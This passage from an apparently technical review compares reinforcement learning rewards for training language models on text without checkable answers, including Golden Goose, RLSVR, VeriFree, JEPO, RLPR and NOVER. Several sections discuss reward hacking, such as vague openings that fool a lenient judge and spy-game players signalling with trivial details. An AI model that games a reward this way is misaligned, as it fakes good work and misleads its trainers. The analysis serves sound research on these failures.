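The judge solves only part of the original problem, because it accepts a paraphrase of the hidden sentence but still rejects a different continuation, however good. If the text says that Marta went home without any bread, the judge accepts "she left empty-handed" but rejects "she tried the supermarket instead." In the team's example of the model's reasoning, the model is given a solution in which both parts of a Fourier transform are already worked out, and it predicts that the next sentence will combine them into the final formula. This case is much easier because there is really only one sensible next step, so the hidden sentence works much like the answer to a mathematics problem.

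Using a judge also makes reward hacking possible again. Since the rule accepts the beginning of a passage, a policy could learn to write vague openings that a lenient judge would match to almost any text. The team doesn't identify the judge or report its error rate, so it's hard to tell whether this happened. The benchmark gains are some evidence against it, because those tests have their own answer keys and a policy that had only learned to get the judge's approval wouldn't improve on them.

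### Turning the gap into multiple choice

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) removes the judge during training by turning the gap into a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 replaces a run of important reasoning steps in a text with a blank, then writes wrong options, or *distractors*, that resemble the missing steps in style and length. The policy sees the passage with the options in random order, and a program checks whether it chose the original steps. Other valid ways to fill the gap don't matter as long as none of them is among the options.

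One of their examples comes from a chemistry textbook, which asks why adding ammonia to copper sulfate gives a dark blue solution and a precipitate. The answer explains that ammonia acts as a weak base and produces hydroxide ions, $\mathrm{OH^-}$. The first equation is blank, and the next one has copper ions combining with hydroxide to form a solid. The options include:

- $\mathrm{NH_3 + OH^- \rightleftharpoons NH_2^- + H_2O}$
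- $\mathrm{NH_3 \rightarrow NH_4^+ + e^-}$
- $\mathrm{NH_3 + H_2O \rightleftharpoons NH_4^+ + OH^-}$
- $\mathrm{NH_3 + H_2O \rightleftharpoons NH_4^+ + O^{2-}}$

The third equation is the original. Counting atoms is enough to reject the second and fourth, because their hydrogens don't balance. The first balances, but it uses up hydroxide, which the next line requires, so rejecting it takes some understanding of the passage.

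A model that picks at random from nine options is right 11% of the time. Ruling out two options by counting atoms raises this only to 14%. If all but two of the options were that easy to reject, a model could reach 50% without knowing any chemistry.

Lu and colleagues compared several formats on their mathematics questions, using ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. When the model had to write the missing steps itself and a judge scored them, it failed every attempt on over 83% of the questions. It mostly failed because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch, so the result doesn't show much about judges. In a multiple-choice format with three options, most questions were too easy because the model could look for flaws in the wrong answers. With nine options, it got some attempts right and others wrong on over 70% of the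 questions, which is the mix GRPO needs.

Lu and colleagues counted successes over 16 attempts, but a model that guessed blindly among nine options would get at least one right with probability $1 - (8/9)^{16}$, about 85%. So a mixed result shows that the question produces a training signal, though the signal may come from luck. Plain GRPO would give two lucky answers out of 16 an advantage of +2.65 each, the same as two well-reasoned ones. Over many questions, luck should mostly average out, because a random guess is equally likely to be right whatever reasoning came before it. Answering by elimination is a bigger worry because it works consistently.

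### What the extra questions added

The main dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, contains over 700,000 tasks made from problems and solutions on a mathematics forum, university textbook questions with answers, and coding problems without tests. Researchers had mostly left this material out of RLVR because a program can't easily check a proof or an explanation several paragraphs long. But the material is still quite different from an ordinary web page, because it consists of questions and answers, and language models had written many of the coding problems and solutions.

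The new questions helped models that had stopped improving. ProRL-1.5B-v2 still got mixed results on only about a quarter of the 136,000 questions in its original training data, compared with around 70% of the new ones. Another 1,100 H100 hours of training on the old data raised its science score by 0.13 points, while adding the new data raised it by 3.48. The gains with the old data and with the new data added were 0.63 and 2.71 points in mathematics, and 0.95 and 2.12 in coding.

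Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a stronger model, ran out of useful questions after only about 300 steps.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (accuracy in %) | Mathematics | Coding | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.21 | 42.63 | 60.26 |
| After 333 steps on existing data | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 |
| After 156 more steps on existing data | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 |
| After 270 more steps with GooseReason added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 |

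The runs in the last two rows branch from the same point but have different numbers of steps, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the run without new data was getting worse in two of the three areas, and more steps would probably not have reversed the decline. Most of the 15 benchmarks are not multiple choice, so the model learned more than how to pick from a list. Some of what it learned may come from GPT-5 rather than from the text. Writing a convincing wrong step requires knowledge of what is wrong with it, and rewarding the policy for rejecting that step passes on some of GPT-5's knowledge.

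The cybersecurity experiment is closer to the original aim of using ordinary web text. Lu and colleagues started from noisy pages that earlier researchers had collected for a cybersecurity model. GPT-5 first extracted or summarized a useful passage, or returned nothing if there wasn't one, and then wrote the question. On one page, someone tries to create 4,000 files whose names all produce the same hash value, a kind of numerical fingerprint, and manages only 61. The missing sentence explains that an attacker could use such collisions in a shared directory to stop a victim from creating a file with a predictable name. One wrong option says that this stops the victim from creating any file at all, even in private directories, which may sound plausible to a reader who overlooks the word "shared".

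Some of the gaps in the web text were easy to fill from context, so Lu and colleagues had the student model attempt each question 16 times and dropped those it got right every time. This removes only the very easy questions, since one that the model answers correctly 90% of the time still survives about four times in five. The filter also doesn't address questions that are unanswerable or that the model gets right by guessing, and Lu and colleagues didn't apply it to the mathematics, coding and science sources.

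Lu and colleagues ended up with about 180,000 cybersecurity questions and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them for 100 steps. Its average score on three cybersecurity tests rose from 74.55% to 78.99%. Most of the gain came from a threat intelligence test, where its score rose from 63.44% to 73.79%. The other two scores rose by 2.27 and 0.70 points. All three tests are multiple choice, like the training questions. The researchers emphasize that the trained model beats Llama-Primus, a larger model with specialized cybersecurity training, but Qwen was already more than 6 points ahead of it before this training.

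### When models eliminate instead of reasoning

Some developers distrust multiple choice altogether. The teams behind the models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either dropped such questions or rewrote them without options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue that the quality of the wrong options matters more than the format. They write the chance that a model with flawed working still picks the right answer as

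$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{flawed working}) = (1-g)\,s + \frac{g}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $g$ is how much of the choice is random guessing, and $s$ is how strongly the model leans towards the right option even though its reasoning is bad. Adding options reduces only the second term. Suppose the choice is half guessing and there are nine options. If the distractors are weak and $s$ is 0.6, flawed working gets rewarded about 36% of the time. Better distractors that bring $s$ down to 0.1 cut this to 11%. Going from nine weak distractors to nineteen would hardly help, since the guessing term is small already.

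To test this, Guo and colleagues took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and removed all but one of the wrong options, or distractors. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when answering incorrectly. They then trained on questions that kept the weakest, a random or the strongest distractor, and tested on questions with all ten options.

| Training questions (test accuracy in %) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
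|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| All ten options | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Weak distractors noticeably hurt performance. Models trained on them soon answered many questions correctly every time, and their outputs got shorter, which suggests that they were skipping the reasoning. Replacing random distractors with strong ones helped by less than a point, so avoiding weak distractors seems to matter most. Part of the advantage of ten options comes from matching the number of options in the test. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of options in both training and testing, models did best when the two numbers were equal and got steadily worse as the difference grew. This suggests that training on multiple choice also teaches habits specific to the format.

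They then built a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation, which repeatedly replaces the weakest distractor with a new one that fools the model more often. They applied it to MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and trained models on the result. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.62% on five medical tests, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.90%. The paper's headline gains of just over 3 points are relative to the untrained models, and the gains over training on the original questions were 1.7 and 2.5 points. Training on the new questions also gave higher average scores than training on the same questions rewritten as short-answer ones.

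The clearest evidence for their explanation is in the models' written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound, and people checked its judgments. Going from two options to ten cut the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. Replacing weak distractors with curated ones cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%, so even well-designed questions still reward flawed reasoning about a tenth of the time.

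The risk with stronger distractors is that some of them may be correct. For 222 of 5,000 medical questions, the procedure produced at least one distractor equivalent to the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer was "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues had a check to catch these cases, while Lu and colleagues decided that GPT-5's questions from their mathematics, coding and science sources needed no further processing. The risk should be higher for a missing passage than for a medical diagnosis, since there are more ways to fill the gap correctly. In the hash-collision example, one of the supposedly wrong options begins by calling deliberate collisions a practical way to disrupt things, which fits the text rather well. Having many valid continuations is therefore still a problem, and the question writer now has to keep them out of the distractors.

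The two papers also differ on which model should write the distractors. GPT-5 wrote all of Golden Goose's, without reference to the mistakes the student model makes. Guo and colleagues found that distractors written by the student worked about as well as those from much larger models, presumably because the student's distractors resemble its actual mistakes.

### Other domains and languages

In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the Golden Goose format to medicine as well as cybersecurity, and to languages other than English. Specialist text is plentiful in English but much scarcer in Korean or Swahili, so they made questions from the English text and translated them. They also made code-switched versions, which mix two languages within one question. Some have the passage in one language and the options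 in the other, and some use both languages within the passage.

They also made the question-writing more careful. A model extracts a passage, picks the span to hide and writes the distractors in separate steps, and a program confirms that the hidden span appears word for word in the passage. During training, they mixed in general mathematics, science and coding tasks to keep the models from overfitting to the fill-in-the-blank format, and found training less stable without these tasks.

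The table shows average accuracy in the target language for models with about 3 billion parameters. The first column gives results for a model trained only on the general tasks, and the other columns are for models also trained on specialist questions.

| Field, language and model (%) | General tasks only | English | Target language | Both, kept separate | With code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
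| Medicine, Korean, Qwen2.5 | 35.01 | 35.02 | 35.18 | 35.04 | 35.94 |
| Medicine, Korean, Llama-3.2 | 22.73 | 26.61 | 26.31 | 27.84 | 28.30 |
| Cybersecurity, Korean, SmolLM3 | 50.23 | 54.63 | 58.50 | 55.77 | 61.47 |
| Cybersecurity, Swahili, SmolLM3 | 40.57 | 40.93 | 42.00 | 41.27 | 42.77 |
| Cybersecurity, Hindi, SmolLM3 | 51.30 | 58.90 | 59.93 | 59.43 | 61.47 |
| Cybersecurity, Japanese, SmolLM3 | 59.23 | 59.93 | 60.60 | 60.60 | 61.83 |

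Code-switching scored highest in every row, sometimes by less than a point. Comparing the first two columns is more relevant to whether hidden passages make good training material, and those results vary a lot. English questions raised scores by 7.6 points on the Hindi tests and 4.4 on the Korean cybersecurity tests, but by less than one point in Swahili and Japanese. In medicine, they helped Llama but did not help Qwen in Korean. Llama's Korean score started near chance, so some of its improvement may come from becoming able to handle the questions at all.

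The tests are again multiple choice, and most of the cybersecurity ones are translations of English benchmarks. Park and colleagues included medical tests originally written in Korean as a check on this. Their results suggest that the format works outside mathematics and science, at least for exam questions, but don't show whether the format would help a model write a medical explanation.

### Hiding a fact about the writer

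*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) scores models' answers to a question about a secret condition instead of comparing their output with the hidden text. RLSVR stands for reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards. The training program sets the condition, which the paper calls $z$, and has models carry out an open-ended task such as summarizing. It then asks them a question about $z$, which they have to answer using only what they wrote. The question might be which output came from the participant with missing information, or what the missing information was. Because the program chose $z$, it can score the answer with a fixed rule.

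The paper's version of this is a game called SpyRL, based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Several participants do the same task, but one of them, the spy, has different information from the rest. They then read each other's work and vote on who the spy is. Suppose four participants have to summarize a news report about a factory closure. Three see the full report, and the spy sees a copy with some paragraphs masked. The three can signal that they saw the full report by covering its main points, such as the number of jobs lost and the reason the company gave. The spy has to work out from the remaining text what a good summary would contain. The game can reward any good summary, because the recorded answer is the spy's identity and not a particular piece of writing.

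This is the neatest answer to the problem of many valid continuations because it needs no reference text. It also needs no external judge, though that claim is slightly misleading, because the fixed scoring rule is applied to votes from language models reading prose. If those models are bad at telling a full summary from a partial one, the reward will be bad too. But training can improve them at this, unlike an ordinary frozen judge.

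The larger problem is that the game rewards participants for being recognized as informed, which they can achieve without writing a good summary. An informed participant could mention a trivial detail from the end of the report, which proves that it saw the whole document but makes the summary worse. Participants trained together might even settle on a signal unrelated to the content. A skilled spy could learn to write vaguely enough to fit any document.

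*From RLVR to RLSVR* applies the game to summarization and creative writing, assuming that success at finding the spy remains closely related to writing quality. This is more plausible for summaries, because omitting the main points both weakens a summary and gives a clue to who wrote it. In creative writing, the spy's story might be the best one in the group, and a dull story can follow its instructions perfectly.

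## How does the probability of a reference answer become a reward?

RLP rewards a thought for making one hidden token more likely, but the same calculation works for a complete answer. Many questions in chemistry, law or medicine come with an answer that someone has already written. A program can compute the probability a model assigns to that answer after a given chain of thought.

The model reads a question $x$ and writes a thought $z$. The training program stops it where its answer would begin and puts the reference answer $a^*$ there instead. The model then processes the whole text in one pass and gives each token of the reference a probability, based on the question, the thought and the reference tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the complete answer:

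$$P(a^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{|a^*|} P(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

where $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference. The model doesn't have to write an answer of its own, and nobody has to judge one. Scoring a text that already exists is also much cheaper than generating a new one. *NOVER* (2025), which introduced one version of this reward, puts the cost of scoring at about 5% of total training time. The repetition shortcut that Dong and colleagues worried about is mostly harmless here, because a thought about a mathematics problem ought to end by stating the answer.

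### VeriFree

The simplest option is to use the probability itself as the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this VeriFree. They show that it has the same objective as ordinary RLVR when only one wording of the answer is correct. If $a$ is the answer that the model samples after its thought, the expected reward in RLVR is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_a P(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

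Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference, so the average reward after a given thought equals the probability of the reference.

VeriFree's advantage is a less noisy reward. Suppose half the model's thoughts give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. A 0/1 reward then averages 0.5 and has a variance of 0.25. The difference between good and bad thoughts, which training needs to detect, accounts for 0.16 of this. The remaining 0.09 comes from chance in which answer the model samples after each thought. VeriFree removes this noise by giving each thought its average reward, 0.9 or 0.1. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the training updates is never higher under VeriFree than under RLVR.

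The expected probability depends both on which thoughts the model writes and on what answer it expects after them, so training adjusts both:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[P(a^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla \log P(z \mid x) + \nabla \log P(a^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

$\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase the quantity after it. The first term makes a thought more likely in proportion to its reward. In practice, Zhou and colleagues subtract from each thought's reward the average reward of the other thoughts about the same question. Without this step, accuracy fell by more than 3 points. The second term is supervised training on the reference answer, weighted by how probable the answer already was.

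VeriFree no longer matches RLVR when an answer has several correct forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6. It rewards only the recorded form, while a good rule-based checker accepts both. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms to a mathematics dataset, results improved slightly.

A character can belong to different tokens depending on its neighbours, so inserting a new answer can change the tokens where it joins the preceding text. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues end the thought one character before the end of the opening answer tag, where no token in the standard vocabularies can span the split. Training was unstable when they split the text after the full tag.

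They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they also trained the same models using a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers against the reference.

| Model and test (accuracy in %) | Before training | With a verifier model | With VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
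| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched the verifier model, and perhaps beat it slightly, with a simpler setup. In another run, the researchers removed all the mathematics questions from the training data, and the model still improved on mathematics tests. These results support using RLVR in more subjects, but they provide little evidence about longer answers, because the training answers were very short and these two tests are multiple choice.

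### JEPO

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the logarithm of the probability. They treat the thought as an unobserved step between question and answer, and they would like to maximize the log-probability of the reference averaged over all the thoughts the model might have. They can't estimate the training update for this quantity without bias from a few samples, so they maximize a lower bound on it:

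$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(a^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log P(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

This is Jensen's inequality, the same property of logarithms used in the single-token case. JEPO, short for Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization, is named after it.

With the same two kinds of thought as before, the left side is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, and the right side is the average of $\log 0.9$ and $\log 0.1$, or −1.20. The two sides are equal only if every thought gives the reference the same probability. The bound therefore favours consistency, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. A model whose thoughts all give the right answer a probability of 0.4 has an average log-probability of −0.92, which is higher than −1.20, even though it would be right only 40% of the time instead of 50% and VeriFree would score it lower.

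To get the training update, write the bound as a sum over thoughts and apply the product rule:

$$\nabla \sum_z P(z \mid x) \log P(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_z \nabla P(z \mid x)\, \log P(a^* \mid x, z) + \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, \nabla \log P(a^* \mid x, z)$$

Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, both sums are averages over thoughts that the model can sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log P(a^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log P(z \mid x) + \nabla \log P(a^* \mid x, z)\Big]$$

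The first term applies reinforcement learning to the thought, with the log-probability as the reward. The second trains the model to reproduce the reference answer. If the model writes no thought, only the second term remains, and JEPO becomes ordinary *supervised fine-tuning*.

JEPO's supervised term has the same weight after every thought, while VeriFree weights its term by the probability of the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues object that a constant weight could encourage bad reasoning. In their example, the model reasons that 7 apples are left, but the correct answer is 6. If the model then gives "6" a probability of 0.02, VeriFree trains on the answer with a weight of 0.02. JEPO uses a weight of 1, which teaches the model to write 6 after reasoning that 7 are left.

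Tang and colleagues had a related problem and made the weight adjustable. For short mathematical answers, a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best, because a larger one led the model to memorize answers regardless of the thought. Longer answers needed a weight of about 1. The objection is therefore weaker for short answers, where the weight can be small, than for the long answers JEPO is meant to handle.

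They also tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of several thoughts before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a^* \mid x, z_i)\Big]$$

In the example, the bound rises from −1.20 with one thought to −0.95 with two and −0.80 with four, approaching the true value of −0.69. Variation among the thoughts also lowers the bound less as their number grows, since one good thought can make up for a bad one.

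Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with RLVR on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. JEPO with four thoughts did about as well on the test questions as RLVR with a symbolic checker, and modestly better with the larger model. They then used about 22,000 problems from the Numina collection, where the checker can't handle at least 40% of the answers. JEPO improved more slowly than RLVR when only the checker scored the answers, but did slightly better when a model judge also reviewed the answers the checker had rejected, especially on the test questions the checker couldn't handle. Using JEPO only for questions where none of the sampled answers passed the checker, and RLVR for the rest, worked well on both measures.

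Finally, Tang and colleagues trained models on mathematical proofs, which have no short answer to check. After the same number of passes through the data, models trained with JEPO predicted unseen reference proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. This comparison favors JEPO, which generates several thoughts for each proof and so uses far more computation per pass. When the researchers removed the supervised term, progress slowed and levelled off at a worse result. They didn't evaluate proofs written by the models, because even frontier models grade proofs unreliably.

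### Other ways to score the answer

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the token probabilities as the reward instead of their product, because one unexpected word can make the product very small. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only to 0.55. The first token might be improbable just because the model would have used a synonym, which is little evidence about the quality of its reasoning.

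RLPR also subtracts the average probability $r'$ that the reference gets without any thought:

$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_t P(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t}) - r',\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

The clip sets negative values to 0. Yu and colleagues subtract $r'$ to remove the influence of the question and the reference, since some answers are easy to predict without thinking. But $r'$ is the same for every thought about a question, so it cancels out under GRPO, just as the second copy of the model does in RLP. Only the clip has an effect, because it gives the same reward to all thoughts that make the answer less likely. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and by 2.4 points on Minerva, a science and mathematics test.

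Training with RLPR on 77,000 questions outside mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven tests from 40.9% to 53.6%. RLVR with a rule-based checker reached 52.6%, an existing model trained with a verifier model reached 52.0%, and a VeriFree model trained by Yu and colleagues reached 49.4%. Switching RLPR back to the product of probabilities cut its TheoremQA score from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% that Qwen2.5-7B scored before training. Zhou and colleagues had avoided this problem by excluding answers with seven or more tokens.

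Yu and colleagues also tested the reward by having people mark sampled answers to 100 questions. They measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On general questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.61 and the verifier model 0.69. The average-probability reward beat the verifier model on both general and mathematical questions, even when the probabilities came from a model with only half a billion parameters.

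*NOVER* uses ranks to deal with unstable reward sizes. It calculates the reference's perplexity after each thought and sorts the thoughts from best to worst. For questions with objective answers, only the best thought earns a reward. For open-ended questions, the best of eight earns 1, the next 7/8, and so on. This prevents a very large improvement on one question from dominating training. But it ranks the thoughts even when the differences between them are meaningless, so eight almost equally useless thoughts still get eight different rewards.

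*NOVER* adds a bonus for thoughts that are both shorter than others in the group and better at predicting the reference. But its perplexity formula pushes in the opposite direction. With $|z|$ tokens in the thought, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\log P(a^* \mid x, z)}{|a^*|\,(1 + \log |z|)}\right)$$

If the reference has an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 10-token thought gets a perplexity of 1.35 and a 100-token thought gets 1.20. The longer thought ranks higher even though the answer is no more likely. The adjustment, which the paper describes as a correction for length bias, in effect rewards longer thoughts, and the bonus for short thoughts only partly offsets this.

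The experiments cover seven datasets, including general reasoning, social stories, emotional understanding and translation. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.1% before training, 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and 47.3% after *NOVER*. On the story dataset, the corresponding scores were 24.2%, 37.9% and 50.8%. In the main comparison, the *NOVER* model led a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs by 7.7 points. This comparison favors the *NOVER* model, because it had trained on questions from the same datasets. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen averaged 46.4% and did much better than the *NOVER* model on the stories, with 67.7%.

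All of these methods score the thought. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score an answer $a$ that the model has written. They ask how likely the reference would be, given that the model had arrived at $a$. To estimate this, they sample several solutions $z_j$ and calculate

$$\rho(a, a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_j P(a \mid x, z_j)\,P(a^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j P(a \mid x, z_j)}$$

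This is the average probability of the reference, with more weight on the solutions that make $a$ likely. It is meant to give credit to correct answers in a different form. One of their examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Suppose the model samples one solution that argues it isn't and one that argues it is, with these made-up probabilities:

| Answer | After the first solution | After the second solution | Reward |
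|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

The paraphrase receives as much reward as the reference, and here slightly more, because both tend to follow the same solution. Exact matching would have given the paraphrase no reward.

Xiao and colleagues also give an example from training in which the reference answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing. They attribute 13's reward to its numerical closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. An answer of 13 gets a high reward if the solutions leading to it also leave a fair chance of 14, as a small counting error might. A common mistake could therefore earn a substantial reward.

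They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. Training with their reward gave a higher average score than training with exact matching, VeriFree, a rule-based checker or a verifier model. Only combining their reward with the rule-based checker did better. When they trained on mathematics instead, their reward did about as well as the checker. With 16 solutions per question, the method needs up to 272 scoring passes, although repeated answers reduce the number.

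### The problem with long answers

Xiao and colleagues' reward, averaged over the model's possible answers, equals the probability of an exact match, so it has the same average as VeriFree's. This is convenient for short answers but a serious problem for a page of text.

Suppose a reference has 500 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.80, which would be very good. The probability of the whole answer is $0.80^{500}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{-49}$. If a better thought raises every token to 0.81, the probability becomes about 500 times higher but is still around $10^{-46}$, which is too close to zero to be a useful reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could bring the rewards back to a normal size. But one thought's reward would usually be so much larger than the rest that training would treat all the others as equally bad.

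The same improvement is easy to see in the log-probability, which rises by 6.2, from −111.6 to −105.4. RLPR's average also rises, from 0.80 to 0.81. Both rewards can therefore give feedback on long answers, but it is harder to tell whether that feedback teaches the model to reason.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, tests this directly. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short mathematical answers. NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which contains responses to everyday instructions, have mostly long answers and about 50,000 examples each. The researchers compared simple versions of the rewards in VeriFree and RLPR, log-probability with and without division by the answer's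 length, and JEPO, but they didn't include *NOVER* or Xiao and colleagues' reward.

When the answers were short, the models learned to solve problems with all the rewards. The table gives the results for Qwen on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training (Qwen on MATH) | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the reference |
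|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no thought | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 |
| RLVR with exact matching | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |

The greedy scores hardly differ. The paper says every likelihood-based reward beat RLVR in this setting, but in its results for Qwen on DeepScaleR, the two log-probability rewards scored 37.9% and 38.1%, and RLVR scored 38.3%. Each result is the average of only two runs, so small differences don't mean much.

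The other two columns reflect what each reward encourages. As with single tokens, exact matching and plain probability push the model to commit to one answer, while a log-probability reward keeps alternatives open, so random sampling picks them more often. The researchers who ran the comparison suspect that this is why plain log-probability did poorly in Tang and colleagues' MATH experiments. Keeping alternatives open does no harm if users only see the most probable answer. The log-probability model also predicted the reference better than supervised fine-tuning did, so the thoughts helped on these problems.

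On long answers, they didn't. The next table shows the perplexity of the reference answer, with the average number of tokens in the thought in brackets. An empty thought counts as 5 tokens because of the formatting.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no thought | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
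| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

The probability reward had no effect on the proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability rewards and the average probability worked much better, but their results were almost identical to those of supervised fine-tuning. The models had almost stopped thinking, with Llama's thoughts about proofs shrinking from 474 tokens to 9, about half of which were formatting. Most of the learning came from the supervised term because there was hardly any thought left to reinforce.

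### Why the thoughts disappear

On the short mathematical answers, the thoughts also got shorter at first but later grew back. To find out why thoughts shrink, the researchers sampled 1,000 thoughts from the untrained models for each of 100 problems per dataset. Among thoughts about the same problem, longer ones tended to make the reference answer less likely. For Llama on the proofs, this pattern vanished when they pooled all the problems. But the training algorithm compares thoughts only with others about the same problem, so it rewarded the shorter ones.

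The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by keeping the model closer to its original behaviour and, separately, by penalizing thoughts below a minimum length. Both methods kept the thoughts longer but made the predictions worse. In case the models weren't used to giving these answers after a thought, the researchers also tried first training Llama to produce the reference proofs after thoughts it had already written, without training it on the thoughts themselves. In later reinforcement learning, its thoughts settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but it still predicted the proofs no better than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of computation.

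Tang and colleagues did get JEPO to beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. The comparison attributes the difference in results to their training runs, which were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Their models were also larger, at 8 and 70 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, and small models may not be able to write useful thoughts about proofs. Even if a longer run would have worked, needing one makes the method much less attractive as a way to use ordinary text with little compute.

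The comparison offers two tentative explanations for the collapse. It may be harder to work out which parts of a long thought helped, so useful long thoughts take longer to learn. Or the model may reason internally while it works through a long answer, so it doesn't need to write the reasoning down first.

The way these methods score the reference suggests another explanation. When the model predicts the 200th token of a proof, it has already been given the first 199 tokens of the correct proof. By then the method is usually clear, so a thought that found it independently adds little. For MATH, the researchers kept only the final answer, so the thought had to supply all the missing steps, whereas a reference proof already includes its steps. This would also explain why longer training might eventually help, since predicting the opening of a proof still depends on finding the right idea.

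### What this leaves of the claim

Most of the tests in these papers have definite right answers, although the titles refer to general reasoning and unverifiable data. VeriFree mostly deals with short answers across many subjects, while RLPR and Xiao and colleagues' reward can handle more varied answers. The methods remove the need for a separate checker, which is useful in chemistry or finance, but the results don't show that a model can learn to reason about questions that call for an essay.

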